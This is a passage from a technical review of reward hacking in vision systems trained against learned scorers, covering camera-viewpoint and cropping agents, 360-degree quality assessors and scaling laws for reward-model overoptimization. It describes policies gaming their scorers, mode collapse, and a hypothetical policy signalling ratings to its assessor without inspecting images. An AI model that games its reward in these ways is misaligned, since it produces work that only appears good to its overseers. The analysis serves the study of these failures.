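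VEN, the network by Wei and colleagues that *GAIT* uses as its scorer, also has known weaknesses. In *Aesthetic Camera Viewpoint Suggestion with 3D Aesthetic Field*, Tang, Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues (2026) found that its scores fluctuate noticeably between nearly identical views. Defects in rendered images can also bias the scores, and in their example they lowered them. They reconstructed scenes from two photographs each and compared the scores of the rendered views with VEN's scores for the real frames. The correlation (PLCC) was 0.66 on a collection of mostly indoor videos and 0.33 on a more varied one. A camera trained on such renderings would partly learn to choose views that render well. *GAIT* should be less affected, because Xie and colleagues used detailed room models and selected those with the fewest visible defects.

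### One photograph instead of a tour

*AutoPhoto* avoids the stationary tour because its robot takes a single photograph, which ends the episode. Before training the robot, AlZayer and colleagues also trained their scorer to give a picture almost the same score after trimming one to five pixels from each side, and to rate well-exposed pictures above copies made too bright or too dark. This should stop the robot from earning reward through tiny shifts or bad lighting. The scorer ranked exposure correctly in 99.7% of cases, compared with 81.0% for VEN.

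A photograph counts as a success if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for 100 sampled views near the starting point. If scores are normally distributed, about 16% of views pass. In 20 rooms not used in training, random actions succeeded in 13.3% of runs. A greedy policy, which tries and undoes every movement before taking the best one, succeeded in 56.6%, and *AutoPhoto* succeeded in 81.7%.

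The greedy policy was limited to sixteen steps, the median for *AutoPhoto*. There are eight possible movements, so if each trial and its reversal count as separate steps, the policy used all sixteen on one decision. AlZayer and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy policy could do well with unlimited time. The comparison therefore shows that *AutoPhoto* finds high-scoring views quickly, but not that people like them, because success was measured by the robot's own scorer.

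People judged only the photographs from a test with a real robot. AlZayer and colleagues showed 28 valid participants pairs made up of the robot's initial view and its final photograph, for 64 photographs in all. Participants preferred the final photograph 63% of the time, counting ties as half, which is less often than the scorer would predict. If scores are normally distributed, a view that passes the threshold outscores a random view 92% of the time, and one that fails does so 42% of the time. With a success rate of 81.7%, the final photograph should outscore the initial view in about 83% of pairs. Scorer errors could explain part of the gap, but so could differences in taste, tied votes and a lower success rate outside the simulator. The participants saw no photographs from the random or greedy policies, so we can't tell from this study how much of the improvement came from the learned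 policy.

### Crops of any shape

In *A2-RL*, the agent starts with the whole picture and adjusts the crop. Li and colleagues reward each step, numbered from t = 0, by

r = sign(new score − old score) − 0.001 × (t + 1) − 5 if the crop is too narrow or too wide

where the last term applies when the aspect ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. The sign keeps training stable, and the step cost, which reaches 0.05 on the fiftieth and last permitted step, discourages long searches. The aspect-ratio penalty discourages strips, since one step outside the permitted range costs as much as five improvements earn.

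In the toy room, an agent could earn this kind of reward by going round in circles. But on FCD, a collection of 348 test photographs with crops drawn by people, the trained agent stopped after 13.6 steps on average, so it did not usually circle until time ran out.

Li and colleagues measured agreement with human crops by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two crops share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 means the crops are identical. The table gives the mean IoU on three collections. For CUHK-ICD, it uses the crops from the first of three annotators.

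| Method | FCD | CUHK-ICD | HCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A2-RL* | 0.663 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| *A2-RL* without the aspect-ratio penalty | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.709 |
| Sliding-window search with the same scorer | 0.633 | 0.740 | – |

Without the penalty, the agent did worse than a search limited to fixed shapes, although both used the same scorer. Probably the scorer overrated some odd shapes and the agent found them. But Li and colleagues do not give the predicted scores for the agent without the penalty, so it may instead have trained badly. When the shapes were fixed, raising the number of windows searched from 137 to 1,125 increased the IoU on FCD from 0.633 to 0.644.

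IoU is an imperfect stand-in for human opinion. A picture can have several good crops, and a crop may overlap well with one a person chose but still cut off somebody's feet.

### When the original is better

In *CropReward*, Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 graduate students to compare crops directly, with ties allowed. Their benchmark, CropBench, contains 1,019 pictures. Each picture has 15 versions, the uncropped original and one crop from each of 14 programs, including *A2-RL*. This gives 105 pairs per picture, or 106,995 in total. Five AI models voted on each pair first, but their votes determined only how many students would judge it.

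Sheng and colleagues turned the judgements into a preference score u for each candidate, with the original fixed at zero. Under the model, ignoring ties, the odds that people prefer candidate i to candidate j are e^(uᵢ − uⱼ) to 1. The odds that people prefer a crop with a score of 1 to the original are therefore about 2.7 to 1, and a score of −1 reverses these odds.

Several programs had a negative mean score, and even the top-ranked ones produced some crops that people liked less than the original. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, had the highest mean. The results may overstate how well the programs crop, because Sheng and colleagues kept only about half of the available pictures, choosing those that cropping seemed likely to improve. People would probably prefer the original more often with ordinary photographs, many of which need no cropping.

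They also tested how well existing scorers agree with people on 100 general pictures and 100 portraits. The table shows the mean SRCC within each picture's set of candidates and how often the scorer's top choice was also people's favourite.

| Scorer | SRCC, general | SRCC, portraits | Favourite found, general | Favourite found, portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGAesQ, an aesthetic scorer | 0.368 | 0.373 | 5% | 5% |
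| GAIC, a crop scorer | 0.410 | 0.446 | 12% | 8% |
| Mean IoU with three expert crops | 0.623 | 0.657 | 21% | 23% |
| CropReward | 0.763 | 0.787 | 30% | 32% |

FGAesQ had the highest SRCC of the general aesthetic scorers, and GAIC had the highest of all the scorers tested without further training on CropBench. Choosing at random would find the favourite 6.7% of the time, so FGAesQ did no better than chance at the task that matters most for a policy trained to maximise a score. Sheng and colleagues did not test the scorers behind *A2-RL*, *AutoPhoto* or *GAIT* in this way, so those may be better or worse.

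CropReward, their own scorer, receives both the original and the crop, so it can take into account what the crop removes. Its training objective is to match the differences between human preference scores. To rate a crop, it subtracts the score that it gives the original:

r(crop) = s(original, crop) − s(original, original)

A positive result predicts that people will prefer the crop, and a negative one that they will prefer the original. Zero therefore means no predicted preference between the two, which it did not mean in *GAIT*. When Sheng and colleagues trained a version without the original as an input, the SRCC on general pictures fell from 0.763 to 0.607.

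### Who judged CropAlign?

Sheng and colleagues then used CropReward to train a cropping policy, CropAlign. They generated eight crops for each of 517,889 unlabelled pictures, kept the crop with the highest predicted score, and discarded the 40% of pictures whose best crop scored lowest. They trained a model to imitate the remaining crops and used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

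The reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input and compares their rewards. Here the policy proposed four crops per picture. A valid crop earned

R = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)) + 0.05

and an invalid answer earned 0. A crop that CropReward rates level with the original earns 0.55, and no crop can earn more than 1.05. This limits the reward for extreme scores. Training also included a small reference penalty.

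However, GRPO weakens the link to the original. Suppose the four crops have relative scores of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, all worse than not cropping. Their rewards are about 0.17, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.43, with a mean of 0.29. The last two are above the mean, so the update makes them more probable. The update favours leaving the picture uncropped only if one of the samples keeps nearly the whole frame. Comparing rewards within the group mostly discards the information that every crop is harmful.

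After reinforcement learning, the mean CropReward score on the CropBench test pictures rose from 2.55 to 3.05. That alone is little evidence of better crops, since the policy was trained to raise this score. The mean IoU with expert crops also rose, from 0.675 to 0.698, which is better evidence because CropReward never trained on those crops. Scores from five of seven other learned scorers rose slightly, while Charm's fell from 5.060 to 5.048 and EditReward's from 0.545 to 0.531. These scores match human judgments so weakly that neither the rises nor the falls are strong evidence.

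Five human annotators per pair compared crops from the finished CropAlign policy with those of six other programs on 500 pictures. CropAlign won 75.7% of the 3,000 comparisons, including 73.2% of those against GPT-5.5. This is the strongest human evidence for any of the systems discussed here, and it makes severe reward hacking unlikely.

But the annotators did not compare CropAlign with the uncropped originals or with the version trained only by imitation. The study therefore does not show whether people think reinforcement learning improved the crops, or how often CropAlign makes a picture worse. The omission is odd because the project had just shown that cropping can do harm. Under the preference model, a score of 3.05 implies odds of about 21 to 1 that the crop beats the original, but nobody has checked that prediction with people.

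### Rewards without a learned aesthetic scorer

Other recent cropping models avoid the problem by leaving out the learned scorer. *CROP* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs come from expert ratings of crops, so there is no separate scorer whose errors the policy could exploit. *CropVLM* (2025) rewards a crop according to how accurately another model answers a question about the picture with the crop's help, and claims that this objective measure reduces reward hacking. This approach suits visual questions but doesn't help someone who wants a more attractive photograph.

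*FrameLite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reinforcement learning but calculates the reward from crops that people drew or rated for the same picture. An odd crop therefore can't earn a high reward merely because it is unlike anything in a network's training data. But a good crop that no annotator considered may earn little, and every training picture needs human annotations. GAICD, one of the collections it uses, has 3,336 pictures, compared with the 310,735 that CropReward labelled for CropAlign.

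## What happens when the viewing policy and the quality predictor are trained together?

The cameras and cropping agents trained to maximize a learned aesthetic score all used a fixed scorer, so any errors it started with remained throughout training. Researchers who assess the quality of 360-degree images can instead train the quality predictor, here called the assessor, alongside the policy that chooses its views, because their goal is to rate the whole panorama accurately and they have a human rating for every training image.

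Training the policy and the quality predictor together makes one kind of reward hacking harder. If the policy finds a viewport that the predictor overrates, the prediction differs from the human rating, and the next update corrects the predictor on that viewport. But the predictor is trained only on the views that the policy chooses, and this can cause mode collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sky and the ground are equally informative about a set of panoramas. The squared error of a prediction from either view starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the predictor is trained on that view. If the policy happens to choose the sky ten times and the ground five times, the errors are 0.35 and 0.59. A reward for accuracy now favours the sky, so the policy chooses it more often and the predictor improves further on it. The policy may end up looking only at the sky, even though the ground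 would have worked equally well.

### How RL-ScanIQA trains its two networks

Wang and colleagues' RL-ScanIQA has 32 candidate viewports, each 90 degrees wide and high, arranged in an 8 × 4 grid around the viewer. The policy is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. It uses features of the whole image to pick its first viewport, then picks six more. The assessor predicts the panorama's rating from these seven views and a global feature of the image. It learns directly from its prediction error, while the policy learns from rewards through PPO.

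Two of the rewards depend on human ratings. One is the negative squared error described earlier, and the other is a ranking reward for putting images in the same order as people did. The remaining rewards do not depend on ratings. At each step, the policy gets more reward for choosing a view that has high grey-level entropy or looks unlike earlier ones, for going somewhere new, and for staying near the equator, where people tend to look. A diversity reward compares whole paths with one another.

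Grey-level entropy measures how evenly the brightness values in a picture are spread, and it is a doubtful guide to damage. A flat patch of sky has an entropy of 0 bits. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels raises this to about 5.4 bits, out of a maximum of 8 for 256 levels. Rewarding entropy therefore steers the policy towards noise, which is useful for assessing quality, but blur and heavy compression tend to remove detail and lower the entropy. An over-compressed sky gets a low step reward both because its entropy is low and because it is far from the equator. Wang and colleagues show pictures in which the policy concentrates on such a sky. If those pictures are typical, the rewards based on human ratings must be outweighing the step rewards there.

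Some terms in the printed PPO objective are signed for maximisation and others for minimisation, so implementing it literally would push at least one term the wrong way. This may be only a misprint, but the main text also omits the reward weights, so the published code is a better guide to the training than the paper.

### What the diversity reward favours

The diversity reward is the coverage of a set of paths minus their mean overlap. Coverage is the share of the 32 viewports that at least one path visits. Overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of viewports that two paths share divided by the number that either visits, averaged over all pairs of paths:

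diversity reward = |all viewports visited| / 32 − mean of |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The table works this out for 15 paths of seven distinct viewports, since the system averages its predictions over 15 paths at test time.

| Set of 15 paths | Coverage | Mean overlap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0.219 | 1.000 | −0.781 |
| Random, but within the same 12 viewports | 0.375 | 0.423 | −0.048 |
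| Random over all 32 viewports | 0.975 | 0.130 | 0.845 |
| Upper limit for any set | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.908 |

The reward strongly discourages identical paths. But random paths score 96% of the way from the collapsed value to the upper limit, and a policy can choose them without looking at the image. A fixed list of 15 well-spread paths, repeated for every panorama, could score slightly higher. In terms of the earlier split of entropy, the reward encourages variety within each image but not dependence of the path on the image.

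The diversity reward even discourages one useful form of dependence. If a panorama's damage lies within 12 viewports, a policy that keeps all its paths there earns 0.89 less diversity reward than random looking. Yet Wang and colleagues present concentration on damaged regions as a strength of their policy. How much the loss matters depends on the weight given to the diversity reward.

The formula also identifies viewports by their grid number and ignores what they show. Neighbours in the same row are 90 degrees wide but only 45 degrees apart, so near the equator they share about half their content, yet the formula treats them as entirely different. A 90-by-90-degree view covers one sixth of the sphere, so six views pointed like the faces of a cube would show everything. A single well-spread path of seven viewports can therefore show most of a panorama, and a policy that collapsed onto such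 a path would lose much less of the scene than a reward of −0.781 suggests.

### Which rewards made a difference?

Wang and colleagues removed groups of rewards and retrained the system on each of three panorama collections. CVIQD has 528 compressed images, OIQA has 320 with compression, blur or noise, and JUFE has 1,032 with damage that varies by region. The table gives the SRCC between predicted and human ratings.

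| Version | CVIQD | OIQA | JUFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 0.968 | 0.941 | 0.816 |
| Without the step rewards | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.754 |
| Without the diversity reward | 0.946 | 0.897 | 0.731 |
| Without the accuracy and ranking rewards | 0.921 | 0.874 | 0.720 |

The performance drops are largest on JUFE, as one would expect when the damage is limited to certain regions and a viewing path can miss it. Removing the diversity reward lowers performance on JUFE by 0.085, nearly as much as removing the two rewards based on human ratings, which lowers it by 0.096. On CVIQD, the corresponding drops are only 0.022 and 0.047.

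Wang and colleagues say they removed the rewards "progressively", which could mean that each row also lacks the rewards removed in the rows above it. In that case, the last version had no rewards. Either way, the policy in the last row received no reward for matching human opinion. The system still scored 0.921 on CVIQD, and its 0.720 on JUFE beats all but two of the 17 other methods compared that don't need a clean original. Most of its accuracy therefore seems to come from the assessor, which can do well even when the policy hasn't been trained to choose useful views.

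The diversity reward could have helped in three ways. Varied paths are more likely to include a damaged region. They also give the assessor more varied training, which would counteract the kind of lock-in described for the sky and the ground. And they make the errors of the 15 predictions less similar, so averaging cancels more of the error. The ablation can't separate these effects, and only the first involves finding damage.

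Another result makes the size of the losses hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues trained the full system only on CVIQD and tested it on JUFE, its SRCC was 0.800, just 0.016 lower than when it was trained on JUFE. Removing the step rewards while still training on JUFE lowered SRCC by 0.062. This would be remarkable transfer, because CVIQD has only compression damage. Perhaps the full system transfers that well, but the reduced versions may also have done worse because their settings were tuned for the full one. The tables don't give the spread across repeated runs, which might help to decide.

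Joint training also isn't necessary for good results on JUFE. GSR-X, from *Perceptual Quality Assessment of 360° Images Based on Generative Scanpath Representation* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), uses a generator developed separately from the quality predictor to produce a set of scanpaths for a given starting point and viewing time. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, GSR-X has a higher SRCC on JUFE than RL-ScanIQA (0.843 against 0.816) but a lower PLCC (0.857 against 0.902).

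### Did the policy avoid collapse?

Wang and colleagues say they designed the rewards to prevent mode collapse, but they don't measure it in the main text. They don't report the policy's entropy there, or the coverage and overlap of its paths with and without the diversity reward. A lower SRCC without that reward doesn't establish collapse, because accuracy can fall for other reasons.

There is indirect evidence that the policy had not collapsed completely within images. The SRCC rose as Wang and colleagues increased the number of paths per panorama from 5 to about 15, then levelled off. Extra copies of one path would not have raised it. Averaging would also be expected to produce the levelling off. If the errors of any two paths have a correlation of c, averaging K paths leaves a fraction c + (1 − c)/K of the error variance of a single path. With c = 0.5, that is 0.60 for 5 paths, 0.53 for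 15 and 0.51 for 50. But random paths would show the same pattern, so this is evidence only that the paths varied.

Collapse across images is harder to rule out. The paper includes heatmaps of the views chosen for two high-quality and two low-quality panoramas. The paths spread out over the good ones and concentrate on damaged areas in the bad ones, which suggests the policy responds to the image. However, four selected examples are limited evidence, and they don't show whether the policy would also look at the sky in a bad panorama whose sky was clean.

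Even a real link between damage and path would have more than one possible explanation. The policy starts from features of the whole image, which may already show that the quality is poor. It could then signal this to the assessor through its choice of views, for example by looking at the sky whenever the image is bad. The assessor would learn to associate many views of sky with a low rating, and the accuracy rewards would reinforce the habit. Predictions would then be accurate without the policy inspecting anything. This failure of joint training is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that it happened in RL-ScanIQA. The assessor's global image feature makes such a signal less necessary, but it also makes the predictions depend less on the chosen views.

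*R3-PCQA* (2026) did measure the entropy of a jointly trained selector. The system rates 3D point clouds, objects stored as large sets of points. It views each object from 20 directions, and in each view a selector trained by reinforcement learning picks one of nine patches for the quality predictor. The predictor trains for 20 epochs (passes through the data) before the two train together for another 20. This warm-up raised the SRCC from 0.890 to 0.902. The gain fits the idea that an untrained predictor gives the selector poor feedback, but it is small, and using 16 patches instead of nine changed the SRCC by about as much.

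During joint training, the selector's normalised entropy fell to about 0.1, where 1 would mean an even choice among the patches. The paper takes this as a sign that the selector had learned to choose confidently. However, the training schedule also lowered the temperature, which controls how sharply the selector favours its preferred option, from 1.0 to 0.5. For example, if the selector gives one patch a probability of 60% and the other eight 5% each at temperature 1.0, its normalised entropy is 0.68. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the favourite gets about 95% and the entropy drops to 0.14, even though the network's preferences haven't changed. Much of the measured fall could therefore come from the schedule.

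Low entropy doesn't show whether a selector's choice of patch depends on the object, because a selector that always took the same corner of the picture would also have an entropy near zero. *R3-PCQA* describes its selector as adaptive, and in three pictured examples the selector picks visibly damaged patches.

### The same scenes in training and testing

The 528 images in CVIQD come from only 16 original scenes, and the 320 in OIQA also come from 16. Wang and colleagues put a random 80% of each collection in the training set and do not say that they kept all versions of a scene in the same set. If they split by image, a typical CVIQD test image would have about 26 other versions of its scene in the training set, and a typical OIQA test image about 15. JUFE has 258 scenes with four versions each, so about 99% of its test images would still have at least one other version of their scene in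 the training set.

If the same scenes appear in the training and test sets, an assessor could learn what each scene looks like undistorted and judge a test image partly by how it differs from that. This would inflate the assessor's measured accuracy and make the policy's task easier, because the policy could learn a good viewing path for each of 16 scenes. Splitting by scene would fix this but leave only about three test scenes in CVIQD or OIQA, too few for a precise estimate.

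Tests on a different collection from the one used in training are more informative. Trained on CVIQD, RL-ScanIQA reached 0.901 on OIQA. Trained on JUFE, it reached 0.771 on CVIQD and 0.755 on OIQA. Much of this performance depends on how the assessor is trained. Wang and colleagues make damaged copies of the training images and teach the assessor to rank a clean version above a mildly damaged one, and that above a badly damaged one. Without the copies and the loss terms that use them, the score of 0.901 fell to 0.782 and the score of 0.771 fell to 0.664. These drops, of 0.119 and 0.107, are larger than any in the reward ablation.

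### Starting from human paths

Fan, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Scanpaths Aid Blind Panoramic Video Quality Assessment*, also train a path generator and an assessor together, but without reinforcement learning or a diversity reward. Their generator first learns to imitate people. From the last five viewing directions, it predicts a probability distribution over the next one, a mixture of three normal distributions. Training minimises the number of bits needed to encode real human paths under these predictions:

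code length = −log₂ P(next human viewing direction | path so far)

A generator needs 2 bits to encode the human choice if it gives that choice a probability of 1/4, and 1 bit if it gives it a probability of 1/2. Next, Fan and colleagues freeze the generator and train the assessor on its paths. Finally, they train both together to predict human ratings.

The last stage needs some way of telling the generator how to change its paths. Instead of making better-rewarded paths more probable, as PPO does, Fan and colleagues write each sampled direction as

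direction = μ + σ × ε

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the network and ε is random noise drawn separately. With ε held fixed, a small change in μ moves the view slightly, which changes the pixels and hence the predicted rating. Calculus can follow this chain back from the rating error to the generator's weights. (Choosing among the three normal distributions is a discrete step, for which they use a smooth approximation.) The method gives a precise direction for each update, but only a local one, because shifting a clean view by a fraction of a degree gives no information about damage behind the viewer.

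Nothing in the joint training stage explicitly stops σ from shrinking until every path is the same. The generator does start with the variety of human paths, though, and joint training is light compared with imitation. On VRVQW, a collection of 502 panoramic videos with real-world defects, it lasts five epochs instead of 100 and starts at one hundredth of the learning rate. Fan and colleagues do not report how much variety remained.

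They compared several sources of paths using the same design of assessor. The table shows the SRCC with human ratings.

| Source of paths | VRVQW | CVIQD | OIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.075 | 0.632 | 0.514 |
| Hand-written rule using entropy and the equator | 0.431 | 0.868 | 0.861 |
| Human viewers | 0.786 | – | – |
| Imitation only, one fixed set of paths | 0.769 | 0.710 | 0.688 |
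| Imitation only, new paths every epoch | 0.781 | 0.830 | 0.798 |
| Imitation, then joint training | 0.805 | 0.928 | 0.914 |

The hand-written rule uses two of the ingredients in RL-ScanIQA's step reward. It does well on compressed still images but poorly on videos with localised defects, where choosing the right place and time to look matters more.

Random paths score too low for the views alone to explain the result. Fan and colleagues attribute the result on VRVQW to its localised defects, but CVIQD consists of compressed images, whose damage should be visible from most directions. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, BRISQUE, a much older hand-designed measure with no viewing path, reached 0.905 on CVIQD. Random views should therefore contain enough information to do better than the 0.632 that random paths scored. The assessor processes each path as a short film, and random jumps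 may produce a film it can't use, especially if it was trained on smoother paths. Fan and colleagues say they fixed the assessor for this comparison, which could mean that they kept its design and retrained it, or that they kept its trained weights.

Joint training improved on imitation with new paths by 0.024, 0.098 and 0.116. The assessor also trains further during the joint stage, so some of these gains may come from that extra training rather than from better paths. A fairer comparison would give the assessor the same extra training with the generator frozen.

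### Do human paths help or hinder?

The two teams seem to disagree about how useful human viewing paths are. When Wang and colleagues replaced their policy's paths on JUFE with recorded human ones, the SRCC fell from 0.816 to 0.724. They say it fell because human paths offered the assessor too little variety in training and because people look at interesting content, while an assessor needs to see damage. But Fan and colleagues got good results by imitating people, and their paths became slightly more human-like after joint training.

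Their results support the first of these reasons. Supplying new paths in every epoch instead of a fixed set raised the SRCC by 0.012 on VRVQW, 0.120 on CVIQD and 0.110 on OIQA. The same generator produced the paths in both cases, so the new paths were more varied but no better aimed. Fan and colleagues compare the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. This makes it more plausible that RL-ScanIQA's diversity reward helps by training the assessor better.

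The claim that people look in the wrong places is harder to test. If it were right, training for accurate ratings should move paths away from human ones. Fan and colleagues found that paths instead moved slightly closer. The distance between generated and human paths fell from 0.556 to 0.536 radians (about 32 to 31 degrees), and their correlation over time rose from 0.781 to 0.805. But both measures use only the most similar pair of paths from the two sets. Twenty identical paths that closely matched one person's would score very well, so the measures can't detect collapse and provide little information about the typical path.

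A more basic problem is that the generator never receives the image. It continues a path using only earlier viewing directions, so it can't turn towards damage in a particular panorama. Its paths could become more human-like even if an image-aware policy would do better by departing from human viewing habits. Wang and colleagues have an image-aware policy, but they don't report how closely its paths resemble human ones.

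The way Wang and colleagues prepared the ratings may also have put human paths at a disadvantage. They averaged JUFE's four ratings per image, although these came from different starting points and viewing times. Suppose people who start facing the damage rate a panorama at 4, while those who start facing away rate it at 8. An assessor given a human path from the second group sees mostly clean views, but its target is the average, 6, rather than that group's 8. Wang and colleagues report similar results with only the 15-second ratings, but they still averaged over the starting points. The generator of Fan and colleagues takes the starting point and viewing time as inputs, so its paths can match the conditions under which people gave their ratings.

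In their other ablation, Wang and colleagues trained the policy to imitate human paths, then froze it and trained the assessor. This version gave an SRCC of 0.651 on JUFE, a drop of 0.165. They conclude that joint training is critical, but this version also lost the rewards for diversity and accuracy, so the drop reflects the combined effect of several changes.

Fan and colleagues tested a version of the generator that takes the video as input. Adding a visual network increased the generator's size from 1 million to 27 million parameters and raised the SRCC from 0.805 to 0.816 on VRVQW, from 0.928 to 0.937 on CVIQD and from 0.914 to 0.925 on OIQA. They judged the gain too small to justify the larger network. Without the visual network, the path doesn't depend on the image at all, which is complete collapse across images in the sense used here, yet the SRCC is only about 0.01 lower. A high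 SRCC on these collections is therefore almost no evidence that a policy adapts its path to the image. Adaptation should matter more on JUFE, where the damage is regional, but Fan and colleagues did not test their generator there, and the ablations of RL-ScanIQA do not include a policy that receives no image input.

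## How far does a scorer drift from human judgement under optimisation, and what makes it harder to exploit?

When a policy is trained against a fixed scorer, its choices usually improve at first by human standards as well as by the score. The improvement by human standards then slows, and with enough training the choices can get worse while the score keeps rising. Measuring this pattern requires trustworthy ratings at many points during training. The studies of cameras and cropping agents asked people only about finished systems, so the best measurements come from language models.

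### The score keeps rising after quality has peaked

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large scorer in place of people to avoid the cost of human ratings. This gold scorer, with 6 billion parameters, picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised a language model against a small scorer and used the gold scorer to check whether the model's answers had really improved.

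They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point π₀ by the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(choice) / π₀(choice)] over the choices that π makes

For example, a policy that starts by choosing equally among 32 viewports and ends by always choosing the same one has moved by log 32, or about 3.47. With d = √KL and the gold score set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

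R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the small scorer rates highest. α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast it erodes. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at a distance of d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

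Larger scorers had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Scorers trained on fewer did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times gave none. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL.

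The earlier calculation with 32 views showed that independent, normally distributed errors never turn a gain into a loss, so they can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers that have moved outside the scorer's training data. They also point out that their set-up leaves out mistakes by human labellers, such as those who believed the robot hand had grasped the object.

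The KL distance at the peak doesn't carry over to a camera policy. In the toy room, a policy that starts with four equally likely views and ends up always choosing the mirror has a KL of only log 4, or about 1.39, from its starting point, but it is already doing all the harm it can. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour while adding little KL.

Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate scorer, can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. The cropping model *CROP* is trained this way, so it too could over-optimise if trained for too long on its pairs of better and worse crops.

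### More data raises the peak slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their upper limit is

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL from the starting policy, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. With little data, moving further from the starting policy gains nothing. With plenty of data, the distance is what holds the gain back.

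They tested the effect of the number of training comparisons, M, using a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and small scorers trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each small scorer, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score. With the smallest scorer, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The exact shape is therefore uncertain for that scorer, but returns diminish quickly under either curve. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from one million comparisons, roughly what the scorer in *GAIT* had, to two million would increase the gain by only about 2.5%.

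Aouad and colleagues tested selection from a fixed set of answers, without training a policy or collecting human judgements. Their limit also assumes that the engineer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Asking people about the views that a policy has begun to favour breaks this assumption, so it might do better.

### A more accurate scorer can train a worse policy

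Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that choosing the scorer that agrees best with people on a test set can backfire. Their scorers were judges, language models that pick the better of two short stories. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on story pairs ranked by Reddit votes, labelled the judges' training data and later rated the policies.

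The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size tested. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing policies, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight settings. The mean gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the gap lay above zero.

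One reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, yet the version from step 250 trained the better policy. Optimising a policy for longer could also cancel the benefit of training the judge. One policy optimised against a trained reasoning judge reached 803 points and then fell to 501, below the 542 points that a policy optimised against an untrained judge had reached by the same step.

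Raychev and colleagues can't say that reasoning caused the difference, because they also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The gold judge also gives only verdicts, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. A high rating didn't rule out mode collapse. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated stage of training under a verdict-only judge opened with the same line.

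For a viewing policy, the practical lesson is to test a scorer on the views that policies choose after training against it.

### What image generators do to picture scorers

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several scorers and tracked other measures during training. HPS predicts which generated pictures people prefer. GDino uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, and ORM uses a language model that also processes images to check whether the picture matches the request.

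| Reward used in training | Measures that rose | Measures that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Correct objects, match to the request | Vivid, over-saturated colours |
| GDino | GDino | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes built around objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes built around objects |

DeQA is a no-reference quality metric, which means it rates a picture without comparing it to a clean original. All the rewards also led to structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. With HPS as the reward, the measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 training steps. He and colleagues report a similar trade-off, in which rewarding a generator for legible text reduced image quality.

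To find out why the scorers let these faults through, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were made for the same request, but only one had a visible fault. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the picture without the fault, counting a tie as half.

| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA, a no-reference quality metric | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% |
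| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

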